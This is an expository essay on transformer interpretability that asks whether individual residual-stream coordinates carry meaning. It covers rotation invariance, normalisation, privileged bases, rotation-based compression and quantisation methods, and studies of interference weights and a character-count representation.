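# Whether the individual coordinates of a transformer's residual stream carry meaning

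## The residual stream, its coordinates and four senses of meaning

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, takes in a text and returns, at each position, a probability for every possible next piece of text. In between, it keeps one long list of numbers for each position, which it changes layer by layer. This list is the residual stream, and each number in it is a coordinate. Small models have hundreds of coordinates per position and large ones can have tens of thousands, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues note in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

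Whether a single coordinate means anything is an open question, and the answer determines which ways of studying a model make sense. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* that if the coordinates are arbitrary, studying them individually reveals nothing that a random mixture of all of them would not also show. If they are not arbitrary, methods that use only the distances and angles between vectors miss something real. The phrase "carries meaning" also covers several different claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

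### From tokens to next-token scores

The model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its embedding matrix has one row of *d* numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and the residual stream at each position starts as the row for the token there. Each layer then changes the stream twice, once with an attention block and once with a feed-forward block, usually called an MLP (multilayer perceptron).

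The attention block moves information between positions using several heads that work in parallel. At a given position, a head assigns a weight to that position and to every earlier one, and the weights sum to one. It multiplies the vector at each of these positions by a matrix that shrinks it, often to 64 or 128 numbers, and takes the weighted average of the results. A second matrix brings the average back to *d* numbers, and the model adds the result to the vector already at the given position.

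The MLP block works on each position separately. A matrix *A* turns the *d* coordinates into a longer list, typically four times as long. A nonlinear function *g* then acts on each number in the longer list by itself, and a matrix *B* maps the result back to *d* numbers. If *x* is the vector before the block, the vector after it is

*x* + *g*(*xA*)*B*.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses "neuron" only for a number output by such a nonlinear function, and "unit" or "dimension" for any other single entry. This distinction is worth keeping because no such function acts on the coordinates of the residual stream. De Varda and colleagues, however, call the coordinates units and sometimes neurons.

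Every block therefore "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding a vector. The stream does no processing of its own. At any depth it is the sum of the token's embedding and everything the blocks have added so far, which is why Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel. The channel is narrow relative to the number of neurons it connects. In a 50-layer model with four times as many MLP neurons per layer as stream coordinates, the layers before the midpoint have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates, and so do the layers after it.

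Before each read, most transformers normalise the vector by subtracting the average of its coordinates, dividing by their standard deviation, and multiplying each coordinate by its own learned number. The last step treats coordinates separately, but one can absorb the learned numbers into the matrix that follows.

After the final layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the stream into one score per token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The loss measures how poor these probabilities are. It is the average, over many positions, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, report a loss of about 3.02 for a model of 200 million parameters, or a typical probability of roughly one in twenty for the right token.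 Training lowers the loss by making many small changes to the matrices, and a procedure called the optimiser works out these changes.

### Axes, directions and features

A list of *d* numbers is also a point in a space of *d* dimensions, where each coordinate has its own axis, called a native axis. A direction is any vector of length one. Most directions mix many coordinates, but a native axis is a direction with one entry equal to one and the rest zero. Multiplying a vector and a direction entry by entry and summing the products gives how far the vector extends along that direction. A matrix does this for many directions at once, so a block can read any direction as easily as a native axis.

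A basis is a set of *d* directions from which one can build every vector in exactly one way. The native axes form a basis. A rotation turns them all together, keeping every length and angle the same, and produces another basis.

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as plural number or positive sentiment. This definition is loose, and in *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three versions of it. If any function of the input counts as a feature, odd mixtures like "cat plus car" count too. Limiting features to properties that people understand would exclude any that a model has discovered and people have not. The researchers tentatively chose properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular. The same difficulty affects any claim that a coordinate matches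 a feature, because the result depends on which features someone tried.

Many researchers assume that models represent features linearly, meaning that each feature has a direction, and when the feature is present at strength *s*, the stream contains *s* times that direction.

A stream with only two coordinates might represent plural number along the first axis and positive sentiment along the second. A plural noun with no emotional colour might then give the vector (3, 0), and an observer could read the plural off the first coordinate. Rotating every vector by 45 degrees turns this one into (2.1, 2.1), which spreads the feature over both coordinates. No information is lost, because a block that reads along the diagonal still gets 3, but an observer can no longer infer much from the first coordinate alone. If the noun also has positive sentiment at strength 3, the rotated vector is (0, 4.2),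 so the first coordinate is zero although the plural is as strong as before.

In a real model, features are spread much more thinly. A feature that points in a random direction contributes around 1/√*d* of its size to each of the *d* coordinates. The model that Elhage and colleagues trained in 2023 has 1,280 coordinates, so the contribution to each is about 1/36 of the feature's size.

In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not all at right angles to each other. In the toy-model paper, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged their directions as a regular pentagon. Features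 arranged this way interfere with each other. If one feature is present at strength 1, a reading along either neighbouring direction gives 0.31 instead of zero, and a reading along either of the two farther directions gives −0.81. A nonlinear function can remove the negative readings, and the positive ones do little harm as long as two features seldom occur together. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *d*, so a high-dimensional stream has room for many more features. But a stream that holds more than *d* features cannot give each one its own coordinate.

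### Privileged and basis-aligned

The terms "basis-aligned" and "privileged" are easy to confuse. Features are basis-aligned when each one lies along a single coordinate, as the plural did before the rotation. They are partially basis-aligned when each one's direction involves only a few coordinates. A basis is privileged when something singles out its axes from all other directions. Elhage and colleagues (2021) called a basis privileged if some part of the network's architecture encourages features to line up with the axes. MLP neurons meet this condition because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. They argued that the residual stream does not meet it, because one can rotate the stream and every matrix that interacts with it without changing the model's behaviour.

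A privileged basis encourages training to align features with its axes, but the features may not end up aligned. Many MLP neurons, for example, respond to several unrelated features. If nothing distinguishes the axes, a feature would lie exactly along one only by coincidence, which is very unlikely in a space of a thousand dimensions.

Researchers also use "privileged" for a property measured after training. In 2023, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found that a few coordinates of the residual stream take extreme values. They took this as a sign of a privileged basis, although the 2021 paper had listed the residual stream as lacking one. The two claims can both be true, because the network's design may not favor any coordinates even if training makes some of them different. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) defines a privileged basis as coordinate directions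 whose statistics differ systematically from the rest. It also argues for a second "privileged" frame, which is set by the token the model is about to predict and is unrelated to the coordinates. In neuroscience, *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (Srivastava, Williams and colleagues, 2025) calls an axis privileged when the same neuron tuning appears consistently across participants.

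It helps to call a basis privileged only if something in the architecture, the objective or the optimiser treats its axes differently from other directions. Unusual statistics after training are then evidence that the basis is privileged.

### Four claims about a coordinate

Someone who says that a coordinate carries meaning may be claiming any of the following.

1. Its statistics are unusual. Over many tokens, its values are larger, or more often extreme, than the values along a random direction.
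2. It recurs. A model that started training from different random weights has a coordinate that responds to the same inputs in the same way.
3. It has content. It tracks some interpretable feature better than a random direction does.
4. The model uses it on its own. Later blocks, or the unembedding, depend on this coordinate by itself, so that changing it alone has a specific effect on the output.

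de Varda and colleagues insist on the difference between recurrence and content. To test for recurrence one needs a second model and no notion of meaning at all, whereas to test for content one needs a list of features from outside. Two models might each have a coordinate that rises and falls on the same few hundred sentences, though nobody can work out what those sentences have in common. That would be recurrence without any known content. Or one model might devote a coordinate to the plural and the other a coordinate to the past tense, so that both have content and neither has a counterpart.

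The evidence on recurrence is mixed. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that the residual streams of nine small models with the same design, trained separately, differ by what looks like a random rotation. de Varda and colleagues compared coordinates across 12 models and found small but very consistent agreement.

A coordinate can have unusual statistics without representing anything in the text. Elhage and colleagues (2021) note that layers don't need to add their own constants if one dimension of the stream always equals one. That coordinate would stand out statistically, and every block that needs a constant would use it, but it would track nothing in the text because it never changes.

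Unusual statistics in a coordinate also don't show that a model needs it. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah trained transformers with fixed random rotations inserted between the residual stream and the blocks. The extreme coordinates vanished from the stream, and the loss was the same to within noise, so a transformer can do without them. An ordinary model may still use the ones it has, though, and finding out would require altering them in that model after training.

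A coordinate can have content even if it responds to several features. Suppose that a coordinate has a correlation of 0.40 with plural number, 0.25 with the past tense and 0.20 with questions, so it doesn't cleanly detect any of them. Suppose also that, after a random rotation, the best of all the new axes reaches only 0.30 with plural number. Then the original coordinate correlates with plural number more strongly than a mixture of coordinates would by luck. De Varda and colleagues make this argument against the view that mixed responses show a coordinate is meaningless. The comparison has to be with the best rotated axis because, among thousands of axes, some will correlate with almost anything.

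Use is the hardest of the four to establish. If a model spread plural number evenly over 100 coordinates that represented nothing else, each coordinate would track the plural perfectly. But a later block that reads the whole direction would add up all 100 contributions, so setting one coordinate to zero would remove only 1% of the signal. The coordinate would have content, but the model would barely depend on it. Researchers who claim that a unit matters therefore usually switch it off and check whether the model loses one particular ability. For a coordinate of the residual stream, they should also remove a random direction of similar size for comparison, because removing anything from the stream is likely to do some damage.

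Neuroscientists have argued for decades over a similar question, whether single neurons detect features or only the joint activity of many neurons carries information. Eichenbaum (2018), in *Barlow versus Hebb*, argued for groups of neurons because single neurons in many brain areas respond to several features at once and change their tuning with the situation. Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022), in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, replied that a population still computes through its individual cells. The parallel with the residual stream is loose, since a biological neuron has its own nonlinear response and in that respect is more like an MLP neuron than a coordinate.

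## The argument that the coordinates are arbitrary

The main argument against giving any single coordinate a meaning rests on how training works and a fact of linear algebra, and requires no measurements.

1. Training selects weights only through the loss.
2. The loss depends on the weights only through the function they compute, meaning the probabilities that the model returns for each text.
3. Rotating the residual stream, along with all the weights that touch it, leaves that function unchanged. The loss therefore cannot prefer one set of coordinates to another.
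4. A coordinate carries meaning only if training preferred it. Therefore no coordinate carries meaning.

Only the third step is a theorem. The first two are simplifications, because an optimiser can treat coordinates differently even where the loss does not, and a training objective can penalise the weights as well as the function they compute. The fourth is an assumption about what it takes for a coordinate to carry meaning.

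### Where the argument comes from

Nobody seems to have published the argument in quite this form. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage and colleagues gave the third step in a single sentence and did not mention the loss. Their definition of a privileged basis supplies the missing reasoning, because if an architecture works equally well after any rotation, nothing in it favors features that line up with the axes. They concluded that looking at the individual dimensions of the residual stream as if they were neurons "doesn't really make sense", and that the same is true of the queries, keys and values inside an attention head. Researchers would have to find interesting directions by other means, as they already did with word embeddings.

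A year later, in *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues argued the point using word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Applying a random linear map *M* to every embedding, and its inverse to the weights that follow, gives an identical model whose individual dimensions are completely different. They listed the transformer's residual stream as another example. They also held that asking whether a neuron is interpretable makes sense only when the basis is privileged, which is close to the fourth step.

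Other passages make a weaker claim than the fourth step. The 2022 paper says there is no reason to *expect* a dimension of a word embedding to differ from any other direction, and Nelson Elhage wrote on his blog, Made of Bugs, that we should not expect the individual dimensions of the stream to have meaning. A coordinate could still have a meaning that nobody had reason to expect. By 2023, Elhage and colleagues were trying to explain why some coordinates did not behave like random directions.

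### Why rotating everything changes nothing

Let *x* be the residual stream at one position, written as a row of *d* numbers, and let *Q* be a *d*-by-*d* rotation matrix. Multiplying *Q* by its transpose *Q*ᵀ, which is *Q* with its rows and columns swapped, gives the identity matrix, so *Q*ᵀ undoes *Q*. (Reflections also have this property, and everything below holds for them too.) The aim is to replace *x* with *xQ* everywhere in the model without changing any output. Leaving normalisation aside for now, four replacements achieve this.

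| Weights | Replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding *E* | *EQ* | The stream starts as *xQ* instead of *x* |
| Reading matrix *A* | *Q*ᵀ*A* | (*xQ*)(*Q*ᵀ*A*) = *xA*, so the block receives the same numbers as before |
| Writing matrix *B* | *BQ* | The block adds a rotated copy of what it used to add |
| Unembedding *U* | *Q*ᵀ*U* | (*xQ*)(*Q*ᵀ*U*) = *xU*, so every token gets the same score |

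For an MLP block, the stream used to change from *x* to *x* + *g*(*xA*)*B*. In the rotated model it starts as *xQ*, and the block computes

*xQ* + *g*(*xQQ*ᵀ*A*)*BQ* = (*x* + *g*(*xA*)*B*)*Q*.

The new stream is the old one, rotated. The reading matrix cancels the rotation before the nonlinear function *g* acts, and the writing matrix restores it afterwards. This means *g* never receives rotated inputs, on which it would behave differently.

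Attention works the same way. A head computes its queries, keys and values by reading from the stream, so all three stay the same. It compares queries with keys to get its attention weights, so the weights don't change, and neither does the weighted average of the values. The output matrix then writes a rotated result to the stream. If the model adds a vector to the stream to mark each token's position, that vector must be rotated along with the embedding. Any constant that a block writes to the stream must also be rotated, but constants it adds after reading stay the same.

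Throughout the model, the stream is *xQ* instead of *x*, until the unembedding removes the rotation. The scores, probabilities and loss are therefore unchanged for every text. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves this for whole transformers and calls it computational invariance.

All the blocks have to share one rotation. Each block adds its output to the stream, and the sum of two vectors rotated differently is not a rotated version of their original sum. *ARO* (2026) describes this as a coupling across the entire network, from the embedding through every layer to the unembedding. Rotating the stream between two layers without changing the rest of the model would break the model.

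Two dimensions are enough to check the arithmetic. Suppose the stream is *x* = (2, 0) and a block reads it by taking its dot product with *r* = (1, 0.5), which gives 2 × 1 + 0 × 0.5 = 2. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives *x* = (1.41, 1.41) and *r* = (0.35, 1.06). Their dot product is 1.41 × 0.35 + 1.41 × 1.06, which is again 2 after rounding. If only *x* were rotated, the dot product would be 2.12.

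### What normalisation allows

The proof also has to cover the normalisation before each read. The simplest kind is RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root mean square, the square root of the average of its squared coordinates. In the example, this is √((4 + 0)/2) = 1.41 before the rotation and √((2 + 2)/2) = 1.41 after it. The root mean square depends only on a vector's length, and rotations preserve length. Normalising a rotated vector therefore gives the same result as rotating a normalised one, as the proof requires. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) shows this for a complete block whose RMSNorm has one learned scale for all coordinates. Real implementations also add a tiny constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) shows that the result still holds, because the divisor still depends only on length.

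RMSNorm does not allow every invertible map, although people often state the argument as if it did. The random linear map *M* in the 2022 paper need not be a rotation, and in 2023 Elhage and colleagues wrote that one could transform the residual stream by any full-rank map and compensate elsewhere. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* proves this for models without normalisation, but the claim fails once the model divides the residual vector by its length.

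When vectors are normalised before they are read, a reader can't always undo a stretch of one coordinate. For example, after the vectors (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2) are normalised, a reader with weights (1, 0.5) outputs 1.41, 0.71 and 1.5. Doubling the first coordinate of each vector gives (4, 0), (0, 2) and (4, 2), which normalise to (1.41, 0), (0, 1.41) and (1.26, 0.63). The first two are the same as before the stretch, so only the original weights still produce the right outputs for them. But those weights now produce 1.58 for the third vector instead of 1.5, so no reader can recover all three original outputs.

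Restricting the allowed maps to rotations preserves the lengths and angles in the stream. If every invertible map were allowed, lengths and angles would be as arbitrary as the coordinates, and it would be pointless to ask whether two vectors are similar. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) also allows multiplying the whole stream by a single positive number shared by all layers, which scales every length by the same factor and keeps the angles the same.

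LayerNorm, the older kind of normalisation, subtracts the average, which removes the part of the vector that points along (1, 1, …, 1). This direction therefore has a special role, and an arbitrary rotation would move it. In the example, which is the worst case, subtracting the average turns (2, 0) into (1, −1) but turns the rotated vector (1.41, 1.41) into (0, 0), so the rotation destroys the information. A rotation is safe only if it leaves the all-ones direction unchanged or reverses it.

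This still gives no coordinate a special role. The all-ones direction contains an equal share of every coordinate, and in a stream with 1,280 coordinates a rotation can turn the other 1,279 dimensions freely while keeping this one fixed. This restriction can also be removed, because subtracting the average is a linear operation and the model can do it when it writes to the stream instead of when it reads. Ashkboos and colleagues build the subtraction into the embedding and all the writing matrices. The coordinates of every vector in the stream then average zero, so the subtraction inside LayerNorm changes nothing and RMSNorm can replace LayerNorm. The new model computes the same function and allows any rotation.

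The learned numbers that multiply each coordinate, called gains, need similar treatment, because multiplying by them does not commute with rotation. If the gains are 1 and 3, the normalised vector (1.41, 0) stays as it is, while its rotated version (1, 1) becomes (1, 3), which is more than twice as long. Absorbing the gains into the next reading matrix and then setting them to one removes the problem. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) writes LayerNorm as a subtraction followed by an RMSNorm, multiplication by the gains and addition of a constant. The neighbouring matrices can absorb every step except the RMSNorm.

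The rotated model is usually still a transformer of the same design, with all gains equal to one. An exception is a model that uses the transpose of its embedding matrix as its unembedding. Rotation preserves this relationship, but multiplying the final gains into the unembedding generally breaks it. The rotated model then has to store two separate matrices, which puts it outside the set of models that training searched over.

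Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, shows that far fewer changes are possible if the gains stay where they are. An RMSNorm model allows reordering the coordinates and flipping the sign of any of them, but not mixing them. A LayerNorm model allows reordering them and flipping all the signs at once. For RMSNorm, the proof assumes that no two coordinates have identical gains in every layer. Sweeney found no such pair in five public models, although up to 345 coordinates shared a gain with another within a single layer. When he tested the permitted changes on seven models, the scores moved by at most 0.00013, which is rounding error, whereas flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, moved them by as much as 106.

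The gains in Sweeney's result are a reason to doubt the first step rather than the third. They lie along the native axes, but the loss depends only on the function, which is the same whether the gains are stored separately or multiplied into the next matrix. The gains do affect the path that training takes, because each one is a separate number that the optimiser adjusts, and each belongs to one coordinate.

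### Rotating trained models in practice

Engineers rotate the residual streams of trained models to make the models smaller, which would badly damage them if the algebra showing that rotation preserves a model's output were wrong. When Elhage and colleagues applied a random rotation to one of their own models in 2023, its loss barely changed.

Ashkboos and colleagues use rotation to shorten the residual stream. They convert the model to RMSNorm, run sample texts through it, and find the directions along which the stream varies most. They then rotate the model so that these directions become its coordinates, sorted from most to least variation, and delete the last ones along with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices. The best directions differ between blocks, so each block gets its own rotation. To keep the residual additions valid, the method inserts an extra matrix between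 blocks that converts from one rotation to the next, which adds some computation.

The rotation doesn't reduce accuracy, so any loss of quality comes from the deletion. Ashkboos and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Deleting a quarter of the coordinates raised perplexity from 9.33 to 9.68 in OPT 66B and from 3.32 to 4.60 in Llama 2 70B. On five tests of common sense and elementary science, OPT kept 99% of its original accuracy and Llama kept 96% with no further training. A little extra training brought Llama to 99%. The smaller Phi-2 kept 87%, or 90% with extra training.

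The *SliceGPT* team had planned a comparison in which they deleted the rows or columns with the smallest values from the original matrices. They dropped the idea because perplexity rose into the thousands after they removed just a few. So the native coordinates do not divide neatly into important and spare ones. This does not show that they are worse than random directions, because *SliceGPT* chooses its rotation to concentrate the variation in as few coordinates as possible, which a random rotation would not do.

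Quantisation, which stores each number in only a few bits, uses rotation for the opposite purpose, to spread values out. Suppose four coordinates hold 8, 0.4, −0.3 and 0.2, and the format has 15 evenly spaced levels between −8 and 8. The levels are 1.14 apart, so the three small values all round to zero. One rotation adds and subtracts the four numbers in different combinations and halves the results, giving 4.15, 3.55, 4.25 and 4.05. The levels now need to cover only −4.25 to 4.25, so they are 0.61 apart, and the total squared error after rounding falls to about a fifth of what it was. The weights absorb the rotation, so the model computes exactly the same function before rounding.

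*QuaRot* (2024) applies this idea to run language models with 4-bit numbers, and *DartQuant* (2025) calibrates the rotation to improve the distribution of the values. *GLF-Q* (2026) applies a similar method to transformers that classify images, where the final classifier takes the place of the unembedding. Other methods choose the rotation for other purposes. *La RoSA* (2025) rotates the activations so that the model can skip many of them, *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) looks for rotations that let the weight matrices fit a more compact form, and *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) again removes dimensions from the stream.

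These methods support the third step on models that people use, but they don't suggest that the native coordinates are statistically ordinary. Spreading values across coordinates helps only if a few coordinates started out much larger than the rest. A rotated model computes the same function as the original, but its coordinates can have very different statistics.

In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) inserted a fixed rotation partway through a 12-layer model with 125 million parameters before training it from scratch. Across 25 runs with 13 different rotations, the models reached the same quality. In other runs, he chose a basis at random and pressured the earlier layers to keep their activations uncorrelated along its axes. The models adopted that basis and did no worse on later tests. These results fit the claim that the loss does not favor any basis, and they suggest that another pressure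 can then determine which basis the model uses. However, the evidence comes from one small design, and the averages leave out runs that failed to converge. The surrounding weights also could not absorb all of the rotations, so some rotations changed more than the coordinates.

### What follows without the fourth step

By the first three steps, every rotation of the stream turns any set of weights that training might produce into another set with exactly the same loss. A rotation in *d* dimensions has *d*(*d* − 1)/2 independent angles, or 818,560 for a stream with 1,280 coordinates, and changing any of them leaves the loss the same. If a feature in the trained model lies exactly along coordinate 17, the loss cannot be the reason, because it would have been just as low with the feature spread over all 1,280 coordinates.

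A prediction about trained models requires two further assumptions. The first is that the initial weights are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution, which looks the same after any rotation. The second is that the optimiser is rotation-equivariant, meaning that rotated starting weights would lead to the same training run in rotated form. Under these assumptions, training is equally likely to produce any rotated version of a model, so on average a coordinate axis will do no better than a random direction on any test, whether of its statistics, its match with a feature or its recurrence in another model. The first step of the argument has to include both assumptions to justify the claim that there is no reason to expect coordinates to be special.

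None of this shows that the coordinates of a particular model are meaningless. Even a random direction in the stream can track a feature to some degree. The weights are fixed after training, so coordinate 17 has definite values on every text, and changing it has definite effects on the output. Britain could have chosen to drive on the right, which is just as safe, but now that it drives on the left, it matters which side of the road a car is on. Training could equally well have produced a rotated version of this model, but concluding from this that coordinate 17 means nothing in this one requires the fourth step.

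## What training on the whole model's loss determines about its parts

The fourth step, that a coordinate carries meaning only if training preferred it, can look obvious to someone who already accepts a broader argument. The broader one doesn't involve rotation:

1. The loss depends only on the probabilities that the whole model returns.
2. All the parts produce those probabilities together, and the loss contains no separate score for any of them.
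3. A part comes to mean something by itself only if training scores it separately.
4. Therefore no part of the model, whether a coordinate, a direction or a weight, need mean anything by itself.

Both arguments start from the loss, but they cover different things. The symmetry argument applies only to coordinates. It does not apply to directions, because if plural number has a direction in the stream, it still has one after a rotation, at the same angles to everything else. It also does not apply to MLP neurons, because their basis is privileged. The broader argument, if it worked, would apply equally to coordinates, directions and neurons, and would cast doubt on most attempts to explain a model by its parts.

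The first two premises are approximately true, since even a penalty on large weights doesn't depend on what a weight does. The third is false because of how training turns one loss into changes to individual weights.

### How one loss trains millions of weights

An optimiser changes each weight using that weight's gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change if only that weight changed. Training therefore computes a separate number for every weight from a single loss value.

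Suppose the final residual stream is (2, 0), and the unembedding vectors for "cats" and "cat" are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both tokens get a score of 2, and if no other token is plausible, each gets a probability of 0.5. If the next token is "cats", the loss is 0.69. Raising the second coordinate by 0.1 changes the scores to 2.1 and 1.9 and lowers the loss to 0.60. Raising the first coordinate by 0.1 raises both scores equally, so the loss stays at 0.69.

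Suppose an MLP neuron writes to the second coordinate. The gradient for its writing weight is the neuron's activity multiplied by the slope of the loss along that coordinate, which here is −1. If the neuron is active mostly before plural nouns, training raises the weight, and if it is active mostly before singular ones, training lowers it. The neuron comes to help predict plurals, though nothing scored it on plurals. Similarly, the heart has the function of pumping blood even though natural selection acts on whole organisms.

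The same example supports part of the symmetry argument. If we rotate the whole example by 45 degrees, the slopes of the loss along the two coordinates become 0.71 and −0.71, so plain gradient descent now changes both. With or without the rotation, it moves the stream along the direction that separates "cats" from "cat". Training gives that direction a function, and each coordinate's share of that function depends on the choice of axes.

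A weight's gradient measures how changing that weight would affect the loss while the other weights stay fixed. A weight may therefore be useful only because it corrects an error that other weights cause, in which case examining it alone would be misleading. When a weight hardly affects the loss, its gradient is close to zero, so training may leave it in place even if its small effect is harmful.

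### Connections that only raise the loss

The best evidence for the broader argument comes from a model small enough to examine connection by connection. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with 256 stream coordinates, 2.9 million weights and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They left out normalisation so that many paths through the model reduce to fixed products of matrices. For example, multiplying the embedding by the unembedding gives, for each pair of tokens, the amount that seeing one token adds directly to the other's score as the next token. They call such numbers virtual weights.

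Training cannot set virtual weights one at a time. There are 16.8 million of them, one for each pair of tokens, but the embedding and unembedding together contain only 2.1 million numbers, and changing any one of these numbers changes 4,096 virtual weights. Interference weights are virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They are thought to arise because so many connections have to pass through a narrow residual stream.

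In one example, the text ends in "ACETYLCHOLIN", whose last token is "IN", and the model can complete it correctly with "E". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this connection raises the loss whenever it affects the output.

The model can still complete the word because it adds the scores from three paths. The direct path from the current token and its position gives its highest score to "Mrs", the attention path to "ely", and the MLP path to "ATION". No path would predict "E" on its own, but all three score it fairly high, and no other token scores as well on all of them.

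Turner and his colleagues judge virtual weights by two measures. The *effectiveness* of a weight is roughly how much the output probabilities would change without it, whether for better or worse. For a virtual weight *w* that feeds the score of one token, it is

½ *w*² × the average of *s*² *p*(1 − *p*),

where *s* is how active the source of the connection is, and *p* is the probability that the model gives the token. A large weight can therefore be very ineffective, if the token it promotes is never plausible when the source is active. The *helpfulness* of a weight is the average amount by which the loss rises when the weight is removed. If the loss falls instead, the weight is harmful.

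These definitions help explain how a connection like the one to "utions" can remain after training. The slope of the loss with respect to a wrong token's score equals the probability that the model gives that token. If that probability is one in a million, removing a virtual weight of 2 lowers the loss at that position by less than a millionth. The same matrix entries also affect thousands of other connections, so changing them could raise the loss by much more than that.

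By this measure, the weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, and both follow "IN" in capitalised text.

To count connections across the whole model, Turner and colleagues replaced the MLP with a transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the MLP's output using more features that are easier to interpret. This gave 331 million virtual weights, over a hundred times the model's parameter count. Removing the least effective 70% of them raised the loss by about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07, compared with a loss of 3.38 for the trained model. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness and 12.7% had no effect.

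Harmful connections are common, but they do little harm. Across the sampled weights, the total benefit of the helpful ones was about 13 times the total damage from the harmful ones. The most effective weights were all helpful, and in each family of connections the most effective helpful weight had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. This is what one would expect if training corrects parts in proportion to their effect on the output.

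Some connections are misleading but harmless. One transcoder feature is active mainly on newlines in code blocks, yet its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. Position also affects the feature through attention, and the two contributions almost cancel, so their sum is roughly constant across positions. Someone who read only the direct weights would wrongly conclude that the feature tracks position.

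The study supports the broader argument by showing that even a connection between two interpretable tokens can be the strongest of its kind and still serve no purpose. It does not show that training leaves behind parameters whose every effect is harmful, because a virtual weight is a product of matrices, and deleting one doesn't correspond to any change that training could have made to the original parameters. The model is also tiny, and its loss was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have removed some of the harm.

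### A count that no single direction holds

A part of a model can have a function even if it is useful only together with other parts. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, has to decide when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. To do this, it has to track how many characters the current line contains, though it receives only tokens, which vary in length. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) shows where this count is in the model and how the model computes it.

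A linear probe, a direction fitted to predict some quantity, explained 98.5% of the variation in the count when applied to the stream after an early layer. But the model's representation of the count extended beyond that direction. When the researchers averaged the stream separately for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of its variation took six dimensions.

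A curve that bends through several dimensions keeps the vectors for all 150 counts at similar lengths and still separates neighbouring counts. If the counts were evenly spaced points on a straight line, either the largest would need enormous vectors or neighbours would be too close together to tell apart. With curves, the model can also compare two counts by rotating one curve to line up with another. Certain attention heads do this with the current count and the line width, so they attend strongly to the previous newline when the line is nearly full.

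Each of the important heads in the first layer writes along something close to a straight line, and the curve appears only in their sum. Five of these heads together predict the count with an *R*² of 0.93, and eleven heads over two layers reach 0.97. The model also combines several heads later, when it computes how much room is left. One head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but other heads give different outputs for the two.

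Gurnee and colleagues then removed the main dimensions of the curve from the stream, which had a large effect on the loss only where the next token was a newline. When they replaced the part of the stream in the six-dimensional subspace with its average for a different count, the model changed where it broke the line. So the subspace has a specific function, and each head contributes to it, though no single head or direction represents the whole count.

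### Whether a coordinate can gain meaning by accident

The symmetry argument's fourth step is vulnerable to a similar objection. Suppose that a model's random starting weights make coordinate 17 slightly larger on plural nouns. Later blocks read from it, and training strengthens both the weights that write the plural there and those that read it. By the end, the model depends on coordinate 17 to handle plurals. With different starting weights, it could have depended on coordinate 904 or a mixture of all the coordinates instead. Training therefore gave coordinate 17 content that later blocks use, even though it did not favor that coordinate over the others.

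Yao, Li and Liu (2026) accept this point in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, although they want researchers to discount properties that depend on how someone happens to describe a model. They argue that anyone claiming more than a fact about one trained model has to show that the property is stable across starting weights and training runs.

So the fourth step is false, but an accident of this kind would rarely align a coordinate closely with a feature. If the initial weights and the optimiser treat all directions alike, training strengthens a feature along whatever direction it points in, and that direction is random relative to the axes. In a stream with 1,280 coordinates, the coordinate closest to a random direction would typically hold about a tenth of the feature's size. Even among a million such features, the most that any coordinate held of any feature would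 be only around 0.17 of its size. A coordinate that held most of a feature would therefore need an explanation other than chance.

Properties that the training loss doesn't determine also differ from one model to the next. In an unreviewed single-author paper, Oskin compared two of his small models that had different starting weights. After he aligned them to match their unembeddings as closely as possible, the directions they used for concepts in the middle of the network were still 89.7 degrees apart on average, about the same as for a random orientation. Repeating the measurement within one model gave differences of about 20 degrees. Someone who had identified the concept directions in one of these models would have had to find them again in the other.

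### What rotation leaves fixed

Even if the coordinates are arbitrary, rotating the residual stream should leave many other facts about a model unchanged. The rotation changes a writing matrix *A* to *Q*ᵀ*A* and a reading matrix *B* to *BQ*, so their product stays the same: (*BQ*)(*Q*ᵀ*A*) = *BA*. The dot product of a written vector and a reading vector also stays the same.

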